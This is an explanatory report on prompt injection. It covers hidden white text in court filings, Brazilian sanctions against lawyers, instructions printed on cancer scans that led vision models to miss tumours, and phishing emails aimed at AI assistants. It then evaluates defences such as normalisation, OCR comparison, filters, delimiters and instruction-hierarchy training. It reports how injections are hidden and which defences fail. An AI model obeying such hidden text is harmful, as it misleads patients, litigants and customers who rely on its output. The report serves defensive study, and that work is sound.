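Koebler (2026) reported in *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* that the motion also contained instructions in white 3-point type. The instructions told any AI model that read the document to agree with it and help reverse the clerk's decision. According to Techdirt's *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings* (2026), Elliott repeated them under the heading and at the end. A reader can't see white letters on a white page, but software that extracts text from a file normally picks them up.

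Two of Elliott's filings had more blank space than his others, which revealed the hidden text. Koebler credits someone working for the court with noticing the extra space, while Bush and Gray (2026), in *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks*, write that Judge Walter Spader Jr. spotted it himself while reviewing the filings on paper. The court warned Elliott about concealing text and ordered him to explain why it should not punish him. He responded with more hidden text, including nonsense in one filing and, on the morning of the hearing, a greeting and a link to a video.

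Elliott told the judge that he had been auditing the court's AI systems as a dutiful citizen. Some of the court's orders were just the word "denied", and he wanted to know whether anyone was reading his filings. He said he had copied part of the instructions into the second filing by mistake, and that the later messages were a joke. In an email to Koebler, he argued that either the court used no AI to review filings and nobody would ever discover the text, or it did and the audit would have confirmed it.

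The court used no AI to process filings, and a person discovered the hidden text. The wording was also unsuited to an audit, because if a court's software had obeyed the instruction, a clerk or judge would have seen the slanted output and Elliott would have seen, at most, a ruling in his favour. His complaint about one-word orders is easier to sympathise with, since they give a litigant no sign that anyone has considered the argument. But as Judge Spader pointed out, he could have raised it in visible text. The judge did not believe the audit explanation and treated the concealment as evidence of bad intent.

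Berman (2026), in *Court Sanction for Plaintiff's Use of Prompt-Injection*, quotes at length from the decision of 6 August. Judge Spader reasoned that a filing communicates with both the court and the opponent, and that both must be able to trust that what they see is what the filer wrote. He compared the hidden text to an ex parte communication, a private approach to the court that the other side cannot see or answer.

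Connecticut had updated its court rules for AI two months earlier. Anyone who signs a filing now vouches that they have independently checked any citations and evidence that generative AI produced (Ward, 2026, *In the age of AI, litigators must read between the lines*). Courts adopted rules like this after lawyers submitted invented cases. Judge Spader observed that such a rule addresses AI output, whereas Elliott had tampered with the input. The judge relied instead on the older duties of good faith and candour, and on the court's inherent authority over its own proceedings.

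The hidden text did not affect any ruling, but Judge Spader still punished the attempt. He stressed that Elliott had aimed it at any tool a reader might use. Those readers included the defendant's lawyers. The court did not use AI to summarise motions, but a law firm that did could have received a slanted summary.

The judge used Google's Gemini to translate a Brazilian ruling on prompt injection, and he checked his authorities with AI features in the legal database Westlaw. He also welcomed the help that AI tools give people who cannot afford a lawyer.

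Judge Spader sanctioned Elliott by withdrawing his permission to file electronically. Elliott must now bring his documents to the clerk's office on paper, where white text leaves no mark, but his lawsuit can continue. Spader called this the narrowest measure that would reliably deal with the conduct. Alston Privacy, a legal blog, links the mild penalty to Elliott's lack of a lawyer. A harsher penalty would not have been surprising, because Elliott had already ignored an explicit warning.

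Bush and Gray describe the decision as apparently the first in the United States to punish prompt injection aimed at a court. They point out that the US patent office could not easily copy the remedy of making an offender file on paper, because it charges $400 for paper filings. They expect it to rely instead on penalties such as making the patent unenforceable. A competitor can also add earlier publications to an applicant's patent file for the examiner to consider. Bush and Gray suggest that hidden text in one of these could mislead the applicant's own lawyers when they analyse it with AI, but they cite no instance of this.

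In 2025 the Louisiana judge Scott Schlegel had already warned, in a passage that Techdirt reproduces, that summarising tools read a document's full text layer and might follow instructions hidden there. Techdirt also mentions informal tests in which lawyers gave several AI models hidden instructions, which some models flagged and others did not.

### Instructions printed on cancer images

Text can also reach a model inside a picture. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) tested whether such text could make a model overlook cancer. They used four models that accept images and text: Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4o, and Reka Core. They left out Google's Gemini 1.5 because its safeguards kept it from processing radiology images. The tests ran from June to September 2024, so the results are a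 historical baseline.

The researchers collected images of confirmed, clearly visible malignant tumours from 18 patients. They used three of each type: CT, MRI and ultrasound scans of the liver, endoscopy pictures, photographs of melanoma, and microscope images of stained tissue. They asked each model to describe each image and fill in a short template. The injected text told the model to report that the organ looked healthy.

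The researchers put the injected text in the typed message, in the image the model had to assess, or in another image shown just before it. Inside images, they made the text large and clear, very small, or almost black on a black background. Scans usually have black backgrounds, so a person could easily miss the almost-black text, much as Connecticut's court staff might have missed white type on a white page.

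The study included 594 attempts, and a physician judged whether each answer missed the tumour. If a model wrote that it was ignoring a lesion because of an instruction, the physician counted the answer as harmless, since the reader would have been warned.

| Model | Tumours missed without injected text | Tumours missed with injected text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
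| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

Clusmann and colleagues define the attack success rate as the increase in missed tumours, which for GPT-4o is 67 percentage points. Lee and colleagues counted every unsafe answer after an injection as a success and reported the controls separately. By that method, GPT-4o's rate in the Clusmann study would be 89 per cent. The two studies' headline figures are therefore not comparable. The studies also used different models and tasks.

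The left-hand column shows that even without injected text, the models missed between a sixth and two-fifths of conspicuous tumours, so they were not ready to read scans unaided. Every image showed a cancer, so the study tested only whether injected text could hide one. It did not test whether injected text could make a model report a tumour in a healthy patient, which could lead to needless biopsies or surgery.

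GPT-4o and Reka Core followed injected instructions in small or faint lettering about as often as those in large, clear lettering. Faint lettering worked less well on the Claude models. Claude 3 Opus missed 69 per cent of tumours when the lettering was clear and 14 per cent when it was faint. It missed 35 per cent with no injection, and the lower rate with faint lettering probably reflects chance in small groups of answers. The researchers had only 18 images and queried the models three times with each version, and the miss rates in the table are based on 509 answers, fewer than the 594 attempts. The large differences are convincing, but the finer comparisons between models and kinds of lettering are less certain.

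Placing the text in the preceding image was generally less effective. The attacks worked on every kind of image. The paper gives average increases in missed tumours for five kinds, ranging from 32 points for ultrasound and endoscopy to 61 points for tissue slides. Only the difference between ultrasound and CT was statistically significant.

Clusmann and colleagues also tried three simple defences: adding a sentence that reminded the model to behave ethically, asking a second copy of the model to look for malicious content and correct the first answer, and doing both. None of these helped Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o or Reka Core. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the ethical reminder cut the share of injections that succeeded from 64.8 to 27.8 per cent.

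Someone could add such text to a scan before it reaches a hospital, since hospitals often receive images from outside radiology practices, on discs or through servers with varying protection. Clusmann and colleagues also mention the connection to an outside AI provider, as well as malicious browser extensions, a route that Lee and colleagues later simulated. In the Clusmann experiment, the researchers added the text themselves in a simulation, and no patient's care depended on the answers. No radiologist reviewed the scans alongside the models' descriptions, so the study does not measure how often a doctor would have caught the error.

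Newer models read images much better, so they may be more likely to notice a tumour but also more likely to read faint injected lettering. The follow-up by Lee and colleagues on later models is a reason not to assume that the weakness disappeared with the 2024 models, but it used text in a patient's message, so it does not give a current miss rate for altered scans.

### Attacks on courts that use AI

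In the Brazilian case whose ruling Judge Spader had translated, an AI tool did process the filing. A labour court in Parauapebas, in the northern state of Pará, uses Galileu, which a labour court in Rio Grande do Sul developed and a national council then made available across the country. According to the developing court's account, reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *Galileo* (2026), Galileu found hidden passages addressed to AI in the petition that opened the case, kept them out of its processing and alerted the user. The judge examined the passages before deciding what to do.

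On 12 May 2026 the judge fined two lawyers 10 per cent of the claim's value and referred them for discipline, according to Bush and Gray. Sagin's *Quando a petição vira armadilha* values the claim at R$842,500.87, which makes the fine about R$84,000.

The hidden text was an instruction for the AI to contest the petition only superficially and leave the documents unchallenged. Contesting a petition is the defendant's job, so the instruction would suit a tool the defendant's lawyers used to draft their reply at least as well as one a judge used. Manipulating either tool would be an attack on the fairness of the case. But a court's scanner protects only the court, so the defendant's lawyers would need their own.

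Other Brazilian cases soon followed. In June, a judge in the state of Paraíba fined a lawyer R$32,800 over hidden commands in a petition, according to PB Agora's *Advogado é multado em quase R$ 33 mil por inserir comandos ocultos* (2026). A labour court punished a lawyer in Bahia after Galileu detected a hidden prompt, according to the OECD's *Lawyer Sanctioned for Prompt Injection Attempt to Manipulate Court AI System* (2026), a machine-written entry in its incident monitor.

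By September the practice had reached the Supreme Court. *Zanin e Moraes votam para multar advogado* (Macia, 2026) reported that two justices had voted to fine a lawyer in the court's first such case. The lawyer admitted the tactic and blamed "anguish". Justice Cristiano Zanin denied using AI for his votes. On 1 October, *Moraes multa advogado do 8 de janeiro por uso de prompt injection* (Maia, 2026) reported that Justice Alexandre de Moraes had fined a lawyer R$5,000. That lawyer represented a defendant accused over the attacks of 8 January 2023, when rioters stormed government buildings in Brasília. *Advogado é multado por comando escondido para driblar IA no STF* (RedeTV!, 2026) covered a Supreme Court fine in November. Some of these reports may concern the same case.

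Unlike the Bunq test and the cancer study, these petitions are real attempts by people with something to gain. They are also a biased sample, because the public knows about them only because software or a person found the hidden text. Injections that worked unnoticed would be missing, so these cases cannot give Galileu's detection rate. They do show that lawyers risked their money and professional standing on the chance that a machine would read a filing and a person would not.

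### Phishing emails and the question of harm

Criminals have started to use prompt injection too. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a campaign that the security company Barracuda analysed in October. Each email targeted both the recipient and the recipient's AI assistant. The recipient saw what looked like internal correspondence with a password-protected attachment, which would have led to stolen credentials or malware if opened. The email also contained hidden text addressed to the assistant. If the recipient overlooked the email, the assistant's summary of the inbox might present it as genuine or urgent and lead the recipient back to it.

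The message came from a public-sector domain and had a trusted spam score, which helped it get past filters that rely on a sender's reputation. Barracuda also described an invoice email with hidden instructions for a summarising assistant to add a false priority task to change a supplier's payment details. An employee who trusted the summary could have sent the next payment to the attacker.

As in the Bunq case, a stranger's text passes through an assistant and comes out looking like something the organisation's own software produced, but Barracuda's examples were written by attackers rather than testers. Barracuda did not state how widespread the campaign was, and Mascellino's report names no victim. A malicious email is evidence that someone tried an injection, but not that an assistant followed it. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) had reported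 in August that criminals were developing tools for this kind of attack on AI agents, so such attempts are likely to become more common.

None of these cases establishes that a model followed injected text and thereby harmed a patient, a bank's customer or a party to a lawsuit. The strongest evidence of real attempts comes from courts, where the known consequences fell on the people who wrote the text. This is only partly reassuring, because courts are unusually likely to expose such attempts. They keep the original document, give it to an opponent who has good reason to examine it, and publish their decisions.

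In June 2026 Brazil's National Council of Justice (CNJ), which oversees the country's courts, warned them that prompt injection was no longer a hypothetical risk. The CNJ's *Nota Técnica N. 2635739* (2026) points out that a summary can look impartial even when a hidden instruction produced it. Banks and hospitals would have at least as much trouble recognising a successful attack. A customer who fell for a false login request would probably report ordinary phishing, and the bank would need a record of the assistant's input to trace the request to a two-cent payment. A hospital would find it just as hard to tell whether a tumour was missed because of injected text or an ordinary error.

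## Checking and reducing input before the model reads it

A successful injection is hard to recognise afterwards, so it makes sense to stop as many as possible before the model reads them. Input validation does this with fixed rules for which text may enter the model's input and in what form. These rules do not interpret what the text means, so persuasive wording cannot change how they apply, but they also cannot detect an attack written in ordinary words.

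OWASP's *Input threats*, a guide to attacks on AI systems, places these rules in the second of seven layers of protection, after the model's own training and instructions. OWASP considers no single layer sufficient. In *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, Goh, Liu and colleagues (2026) also put input validation second in their proposed framework for health systems, after checks on who is using the assistant and how often. They want developers to screen medical notes, imported documents and web content as well as what users type. A hospital buying an assistant should therefore ask which of these the product checks. Goh and colleagues acknowledge that their framework still needs testing in real health systems.

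OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)* turns such advice into requirements an auditor can test. One of its twelve chapters covers input validation, and OWASP recommends the strictest of the standard's three levels for regulated industries and safety-critical AI.

### File types and length

The first rule is to refuse files that the task does not need. If a bank asks for a payslip as a PDF, software can reject spreadsheets, recordings and web pages, checking each file's contents as well as its name. This removes some of the places where attackers can hide instructions, which include images, audio and document metadata. It does not block instructions in the text of a PDF that the bank accepts, and a customer who has only a photograph of the payslip will need another way to send it.

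Software can also limit the length of each field. Salesforce's *Validate User-Controlled Data Added to a Prompt* advises developers to set such limits, list the permitted characters, and leave out any data that fails these checks. Length limits hinder attacks that depend on an elaborate fictional scenario. OWASP adds that very long input can make safety instructions harder for both the model and human reviewers to notice.

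A length limit can miss an injection, which may be only one sentence long. The payment description used against Bunq's assistant had to fit in a field meant for short messages. An attacker can also split an instruction across several inputs that look harmless separately. A limit tight enough to prevent these attacks would exclude most discharge summaries. When a document is too long, the software should reject it and say so, because a summary of a record shortened without notice could omit an allergy on the last page.

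### Invisible and look-alike characters

Unicode, the standard computers use to store text as numbered characters, includes some characters that are invisible. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026) tested whether five leading models would follow instructions written in them, and graded 8,308 outputs. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models tended to decode different kinds of hidden text. An operator that removes only the characters its current model can decode may therefore become vulnerable again if it switches to another supplier's model.

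Normalisation converts text to one standard form. Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute tells programmers to normalise input before validating it, because Unicode can represent the same string in many ways and a check that looks for one will miss the others. OWASP recommends removing invisible characters and suggests normalising to NFKC, a form that replaces variants such as extra-wide letters with plain ones.

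Look-alike letters survive both steps. Goh and colleagues give the example of a question about the lethal dose of aspirin. A safeguard that blocks the ordinary spelling might miss the same question written with a few Cyrillic letters. OWASP advises converting look-alikes to a common form before comparing words, and treating a word that mixes alphabets as suspicious. Converting capitals to lowercase can also cause errors. On a computer set to Turkish, a capital I becomes a dotless ı, so a search for a forbidden word containing that letter may miss it.

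These rules can damage medical text. NFKC turns a raised 9 into an ordinary one, so a platelet count of 150 × 10⁹ per litre becomes 150 × 109. It also turns "1½ tablets" into "11⁄2 tablets". The usual abbreviation for micrograms, μg, mixes a Greek letter with a Latin one, so a rule against mixed alphabets would flag many doses. A clinic should rewrite powers and fractions in a plain form before applying the rules, and exempt the units it uses. A rule against invisible characters would also affect some languages, such as Persian, whose correct spelling uses one to keep certain letters apart.

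*Unvalidated Trust* (2025) recommends comparing the raw text with the normalised version and logging every character the software removed or replaced. If risky characters appear near code or a database query, the software should require approval before continuing. Hospitals and courts have another reason to keep the raw text, since they may later need it as evidence.

### Comparing the page with the extracted text

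White letters on a white page, as in the Connecticut filings, pass through normalisation because the characters are ordinary. *PhantomLint* (2025) describes software that can find them. It takes a block of text extracted from a document, finds the smallest part of the page that contains it, and renders that part as an image. It then reads the visible words from the image with optical character recognition (OCR). Any extracted text missing from the OCR result is evidence of hidden text.

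*PhantomLint* flags hidden words only if they look like a prompt, which should reduce false alarms from OCR errors. A court might prefer to flag every hidden passage, since a litigant has no good reason to hide words from the other side.

This comparison could have exposed the Connecticut text, but not the injected words in the cancer images, which were part of the picture and left no extracted text to compare. *CrackedPDFs* (2026) warns that checking only the embedded text may miss an attack in the rendered page, while checking only the OCR result may miss text hidden inside the file. OCR is also less accurate on handwriting and poor scans, which hospitals and courts still receive. An operator could give the model only the OCR result, and the model would then read roughly what a person sees, but with some names and doses misread.

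Web pages can also hide text in their markup, the code that controls layout. Guo and Wei (*Hidden-in-Plain-Text*, 2026) measured how much removing this text and normalising characters helps. They built 6,200 pages resembling social media, with instructions hidden in five kinds of place. Four open models, all now at least two years old, answered questions using the pages, and Guo and Wei used an automatic detector to judge how often the models followed the injected instructions.

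| Hiding place | No cleaning | Hidden markup removed | Characters normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden passages | 34.0% | 12.3% | 33.1% |
| Text positioned off the screen | 30.1% | 9.8% | 29.3% |
| Image descriptions | 27.8% | 11.1% | 27.0% |
| Labels for screen readers | 9.6% | 9.3% | 9.4% |
| Invisible characters | 23.2% | 23.0% | 7.8% |
| Average | 24.9% | 13.1% | 21.3% |

Removing markup worked on three of the hiding places and normalisation on one, and neither made much difference elsewhere. When Guo and Wei combined both rules with a requirement that the model cite a retrieved passage for every sentence, the average fell to 4.7 per cent. That figure overstates the effect of input validation, because the citation requirement applies to the answer rather than the input. Taking the better of the two cleaning rules for each hiding place gives an average of about 10 per cent, which is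 a fairer estimate of what cleaning could achieve alone.

The drawbacks were small in these tests. Removing markup added 31 milliseconds to a typical response time of about one second, and normalisation added 5. Together they reduced the share of questions the system could answer by about two percentage points. That loss may be tolerable on a shopping site, but a clinic would want to know which questions were affected.

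When the researchers adapted the attacks, the success rate on 2,350 real web pages with hidden markup removed rose from 12.0 to 15.8 per cent.

Careless cleaning can also change the meaning of a record, because laboratory results use the same angle brackets as web markup. A rule that deletes everything from "<" to the next ">" would turn "potassium <3.5 on Monday, >5.5 on Friday" into "potassium 5.5 on Friday".

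### Replacing sentences with typed fields

A typed field accepts only a particular kind of value, such as a date, a number within a range or an item from a list. According to MITRE, a US non-profit that catalogues software weaknesses, ordinary validation can check a value's syntax and type, its consistency with other data, its compliance with business rules, and proof of who supplied it. An attacker cannot write a sentence in a field that accepts only a number, so typed fields are stronger than the cleaning rules wherever the task allows them. They also exclude any input the form's designer did not foresee.

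A value in the correct format can still be wrong. OWASP describes a malicious tool that returns correctly structured data with an altered recipient or file path. The assistant's software accepts the data and carries out the wrong action. Software should therefore check important values against a separate record that the sender cannot change.

If a language model converts a sentence into a code, that model reads the untrusted text, and an injection may make it choose the wrong code. Software can still reject any code that is not on the list, which limits the damage. Asking the user to pick from the list directly avoids the problem.

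### Leaving out what the question does not need

An instruction has no effect if it is in a field the assistant never reads. Blue41 discussed several remedies with Bunq, including leaving out payment descriptions. Ordinary software should choose which fields to supply before the model receives any untrusted text, because otherwise an injection could cause the model to request more fields.

RAND, a research organisation, recommends pattern matching to find and redact sensitive information before processing. This limits what an attacker can extract, but an injected instruction that contains no names or account numbers will still reach the model. Leaving out an entire field keeps both the sensitive information and any instructions in that field from the model.

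Goh and colleagues recommend that a hospital's clinical governance and IT security teams assess which data an assistant will access before they approve it. They also recommend separate session memory for each user of a patient-facing chatbot. Within one user's session, retrieved documents and earlier replies can also cause problems because they may remain in the model's input after the conversation moves on. OWASP suggests clearing or compressing this material between tasks where the risk justifies it.

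If the input is reduced, the assistant may miss something important. For example, a doctor may have recorded a drug reaction in an old letter without adding it to the allergy list. If the software supplies only the list, the model cannot find the reaction.

### Labelling the source of what remains

The remaining text enters the model's input with a label such as "letter from outside clinic, received 3 March". OWASP recommends setting such text apart with consistent, hard-to-imitate markers or in separate fields of a structured format such as JSON, and telling the model to ignore any commands inside it. Software should also neutralise anything in the text that resembles a marker or role tag, because otherwise an outsider could make part of a letter look as if it came from the operator.

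Labels leave the document intact and help a clinician trace a statement to its source. As a defence, though, they have the same weakness as role tags, and OWASP cautions that most current models cannot be guaranteed to ignore a marked passage. Guo and Wei told models in the prompt not to follow instructions in retrieved pages, but the older models still followed them about a quarter of the time when the pages had not been cleaned.

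### A prescription-refill form

Suppose a clinic's refill form has a single text box. A patient writes, "Lisinopril 10 again please, three months' worth as I'm going away. Had a dry cough for a few weeks." The software passes the whole message to an assistant, which drafts a renewal for a clinician.

A redesigned form lists the medicines on the patient's current record. The patient picks lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug, and the form sends the clinic's code for it, a strength of 10 mg and a quantity of 90 tablets. The clinic's server checks that the record has an active prescription for that drug at that strength, and that the quantity is a whole number within the prescriber's limit. The checks must run on the server because a user can alter a form in their own browser. If any check fails, a staff member takes over. Otherwise, the assistant receives the three values and the date of the last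 supply, each with a source label.

The patient describes the cough in a separate comment box. The software shows the comment to a nurse or pharmacist beside the request and never adds it to the model's input. The system should hold the renewal until one of them has read the comment, because a dry cough is a well-known side effect of lisinopril and may be a reason to change the drug.

| Where an attacker acts | Old form | New form |
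|---|---|---|
| Text typed into the request | Reaches the model | Cannot enter, because the request accepts no sentences |
| Invisible characters in the request | Reach the model | Fail the check, because no valid code contains them |
| Text in the patient's comment | Reaches the model with the request | Goes to a person, and reaches the model only if someone pastes it in |
| Browser extension that alters the request | Can send any text to the model | Can only substitute another drug or quantity that the record allows |
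| Letter imported into the patient's record | Reaches the model if the assistant retrieves it | Reaches the model if the assistant retrieves it |

A fake bulletin like Mindgard's could no longer reach the model through the request. The imported letter is still a problem if the assistant reads correspondence to check whether a renewal is safe. The clinic could supply the latest kidney test as a number, but a specialist's reasons for changing a dose would be much harder to fit into a field.

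After the redesign, a request consists of three checked values, so ordinary software can prepare the renewal without a language model. A model is more useful for summarising the letters, but most of the remaining risk is also in that task.

### Why validation works better for databases

Parameterised queries protect a database even when a field must accept any character, but language models have no equivalent. OWASP notes that natural language is harder to validate than strict syntax such as SQL because it is so flexible, and no character or word reliably identifies a sentence as an attack.

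A rule that rejected commands and requests would block much of a hospital's or court's incoming mail. Discharge letters properly contain instructions such as "Stop warfarin and repeat the blood test on Monday", and court motions ask the court to do something. But accepting such text would let through any injection written in the same style. In Guo and Wei's tests, instructions in plainly visible text made up 49 per cent of the attacks that got past the defences.

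Some injections work without a command, such as the invented guideline excerpts that Lee and colleagues used. A digital signature, one of the proofs of origin on MITRE's list, could help against these. A medical assistant that accepted dose changes only from notices signed by the regulator would have rejected Mindgard's bulletins. But a signature proves only who sent a document, so it would not have stopped Elliott, who filed his hidden text under his own name.

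Operators can reduce the risk by accepting less free text, but professionals in much of regulated work need the details it contains. A code for chest pain doesn't record whether the pain starts when the patient climbs stairs and eases with rest, a pattern that points to the heart. A bank that reduces a complaint to "disputed late fee" may lose the customer's explanation that they were in hospital when the payment was due. A judge could not decide a case from a pleading reduced to "breach of contract, $40,000".

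## Detecting injected instructions and training models to ignore them

Hospitals, banks and courts need free text, so some of it has to reach the model. An operator can scan that text for injected instructions, mark it as data, or choose a model whose developer trained it to ignore instructions in documents. Researchers had proposed all three approaches by the end of 2024. Training has improved the most since then, at least in the tests that developers publish. Those tests mostly cover harmful actions such as data theft and unauthorised payments, rather than false medical advice.

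### Scoring text with a filter

A filter is a classifier or second model, trained on labelled examples of injections and harmless text, that checks whether text contains an injection. Software gives the filter each user message or retrieved document, split into passages if it is long, and the filter returns a score for each passage, typically between 0 and 1. If the score is below a threshold, the passage goes on to the assistant. Otherwise, the software can block the passage, delete it or send it to a member of staff.

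The operator chooses the detection threshold. A lower threshold catches more injections but also blocks more harmless text, so a detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate at the same threshold.

Filters vary a lot in size. Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026), in *The Model Knows Better*, tested several on medical cases. PromptGuard 2, the smallest, has 86 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and takes little compute to run on every message. PromptArmor uses a full language model to find and delete injected text, leaving the rest of the document for the assistant. Because that model also reads the untrusted text, an attacker can aim an injection at it too.

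*What the model knows but does not say* (Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which input filters detected 60 to 80 per cent of injection attempts. When attacks are rare, even a much better filter can flag more legitimate inputs than attacks.

### Why most alerts can be false

Suppose an organisation receives 1,000,000 messages, of which 100 contain an injection. Its filter catches 95 per cent of injections and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless messages. It catches 95 injections, misses 5, and flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless messages. This means 95 of its 10,094 alerts, or 0.94 per cent, are real.

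In general, if a share *p* of messages contain an injection, and the filter has detection rate *t* and false-alarm rate *f*, then

share of alerts that are real = *pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

When *p* is tiny, false alarms outnumber real ones unless *f* is tiny as well. For half the alerts in this example to be real, the filter could flag only about one in 10,500 harmless messages. Raising the detection rate to 100 per cent would barely help, because it would add only five real alerts.

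If staff spent two minutes on each alert, they would work for 336 hours and find a real injection about every three and a half hours. They would probably start to dismiss alerts without reading them properly. If the software blocked every flagged message instead, it would refuse genuine messages from nearly 10,000 people.

Hauke and colleagues also cite PIShield, a 2025 detector that examines a model's internal activity. It averaged a false-alarm rate of 0.5 per cent and a miss rate of 1.4 per cent. On the same million messages, it would catch about 99 injections and raise about 5,000 false alarms, so 2 per cent of its alerts would be correct.

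If a filter scores each passage separately, longer documents are more likely to trigger a false alarm. With a 1 per cent false-alarm rate per passage, a harmless discharge summary of 20 passages would have an 18 per cent chance of triggering at least one alert, assuming the errors are independent. Buyers therefore need to know whether a vendor's false-alarm rate applies to passages or to whole documents.

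### Orders that belong in the record

Genuine instructions in documents cause problems for filters as well as for fixed input rules. For example, a corrected laboratory report may tell readers to disregard the previous result, and a contract amendment may override earlier terms. Vendors often measure false alarms on everyday text, but a filter may flag sentences like these far more often than it flags ordinary email.

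An operator can raise the filter's threshold or retrain it on genuine records until it passes legitimate orders, but it will then pass similar injections too. The same order to stop a blood thinner is proper if the patient's cardiologist wrote it and dangerous if a stranger did. To distinguish the two, the filter would need information about who wrote the order, which the text itself does not provide.

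Filters that look for instructions are also likely to miss injections that contain no command, such as the payment text at Bunq or the invented evidence in the *JAMA Network Open* experiment. To catch a false medical claim, a filter would need medical knowledge and often the details of the case.

### Marking text with delimiters or an encoding

Developers can place delimiters around an untrusted document, as OWASP recommends, and use the system prompt to instruct the model to ignore any commands between them. A variation called the sandwich repeats the user's task after the document, so that the last instruction the model reads is the user's.

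An encoding marks the whole document instead of only its ends. The software might put an unusual character between every pair of words, or rewrite the text in Base64, a standard scheme that represents data with 64 plain characters. The system prompt explains the change, so every part of the text signals to the model that it is reading data. Heavier encodings give a clearer signal but are poorly suited to medical records, because a model that decodes them imperfectly could misread a name or a dose.

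Both methods add little overhead and need no retraining. Like role tags, they work only if the model follows the marking, and they are designed to stop commands. A clinical assistant should not follow instructions in a letter from another hospital, but it should normally accept what the letter reports about the patient. Marking the letter as data does not make the model less likely to accept a false report.

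### Training a model to rank instructions

Developers try to train models to treat instructions differently depending on where they appear. In 2024, OpenAI described one such method, the instruction hierarchy, which teaches a model to rank instructions by their role tags, from the system prompt down to fetched material. The training examples include lower-ranked instructions that are compatible with higher-ranked ones and others that conflict with them. For example, a clinic's assistant would be trained to answer in Spanish if a patient asks, but to keep following the clinic's rule on doses even if the patient asks it to ignore the rule.

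StruQ, also from 2024, puts the operator's instruction and the data in separate sections of the input, with reserved tokens between them. Software removes any copies of those tokens from the data, so a document cannot imitate the boundary. Some training examples contain an instruction in the data section, and the correct reply to these follows only the operator's instruction.

SecAlign, from the same line of research, shows the model a good reply and a bad one. Let *x* be an input in which the operator asks for a summary of a letter, and the letter contains an injection. Let *y*⁺ be a reply that summarises the letter and *y*⁻ a reply that follows the injection. Training adjusts the model to increase

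log P(*y*⁺ | *x*) − log P(*y*⁻ | *x*)

compared with the model it started from. StruQ mainly makes the good reply more likely, whereas SecAlign also makes the bad reply less likely.

StruQ puts instructions and data in separate sections, much like the parameterised queries that protect databases, but the model still processes both sections as one sequence. Training makes the model less likely to follow instructions in the data section but doesn't rule it out.

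### The three approaches on the same medical cases

Sakib and colleagues compared these approaches in October 2026. They used 591 multiple-choice questions from the US medical licensing exam, each describing a patient. They added one passage arguing for a wrong answer to each question, and repeated this with eight kinds of passage. Two kinds contained instructions to the model, and six contained claims meant to persuade it, such as that specialists agreed on the wrong treatment.

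The tests covered single models and multi-agent systems, in which several copies of a model take on clinical roles and discuss the case. One of these systems, MDAgents, gives an easy case to one simulated clinician and a harder one to a team. The table shows how often the system changed a correct answer to the attacker's choice. Qwen is Qwen3.8-27B and Llama is Llama-3.3-70B, both open models that anyone can download.

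| Defence | Single Qwen | MDAgents, Qwen | Single Llama | MDAgents, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.7% | 26.8% | 52.2% | 60.9% |
| Warning in the prompt | 20.1% | 18.7% | 51.0% | 61.1% |
| Sandwich | 23.6% | 25.7% | 52.6% | 55.5% |
| Delimiters | 30.3% | 27.8% | 53.6% | 62.0% |
| PromptGuard 2 (filter) | 18.3% | 18.7% | 27.5% | 36.3% |
| DataSentinel (filter) | 18.7% | 18.3% | 29.0% | 37.0% |
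| PromptArmor (filter) | 14.3% | 15.0% | 17.7% | 23.9% |
| Meta-SecAlign (training) | – | – | 48.9% | 54.7% |

Delimiters made no useful difference to any of these four systems. A plain warning helped Qwen but not Llama. The filters did better, and PromptArmor did best, but even with PromptArmor, injected instructions could still change between one in seven and one in four of the correct answers.

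Meta-SecAlign is a Llama model trained with a later version of SecAlign. It barely reduced the attacks' success, and when there was no attack, it answered 61.9 per cent of medical questions correctly in MDAgents, compared with 81.4 per cent for ordinary Llama. A hospital that used it for this task would lose more from the extra errors than it gained in protection, unless attacks were very common.

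The averages combine quite different results for different kinds of passage. For MDAgents, each of the two kinds that gave instructions was stopped by at least one of these defences. Even the best defence against the false report of expert agreement let the attack succeed in 31 per cent of cases with Qwen and 44 per cent with Llama.

PromptGuard 2 and DataSentinel did not reduce accuracy on cases without an attack, so they must have flagged few, if any, of them. But the cases were exam questions, which contain far fewer orders than a real patient's file, so the experiment gives little idea of how many false alarms a hospital would get.

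Discussion among several agents did not reliably help either. Every agent reads the same record, including the injected passage, so a second opinion from another copy of the model is much less useful. In MDAgents with Llama, most of a team agreed on a wrong answer in about a fifth of records without an attack and in almost two thirds of records with one.

### Resistance in recent system cards

The largest developers now train their models against injections that another AI system generates. OpenAI's attacking system, GPT-Red, searches for injections that work on OpenAI's models, and the company then trains its models on them. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that in August 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol failed against 0.05 per cent of direct attacks and 3.77 per cent of indirect ones.

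OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the September model resisted 99.99 per cent of direct attacks and 99.79 per cent of indirect ones in the company's tests. About 21 in 10,000 indirect attacks succeeded, down from 377 with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI has retired two of its older injection tests because recent models pass nearly every case in them.

The choice of model matters even within one family. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI's October update gave GPT-6 Sol a score of 97.13 per cent against indirect attacks. That is about 287 successful attacks per 10,000 attempts, almost 14 times Astra's rate if the two tests are comparable. An operator who relies on the strongest model's score but builds on another model may get much less protection than expected.

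OpenAI uses GPT-Red both to train its models and to run these tests, so the scores may overstate the models' resistance to attack. The security company Gray Swan provides an outside check, with 1,810 attacks from its testing contests earlier in 2026. It estimated that at least one of 15 attempts at a given goal would succeed 8.5 per cent of the time against Astra and 27.0 per cent of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol.

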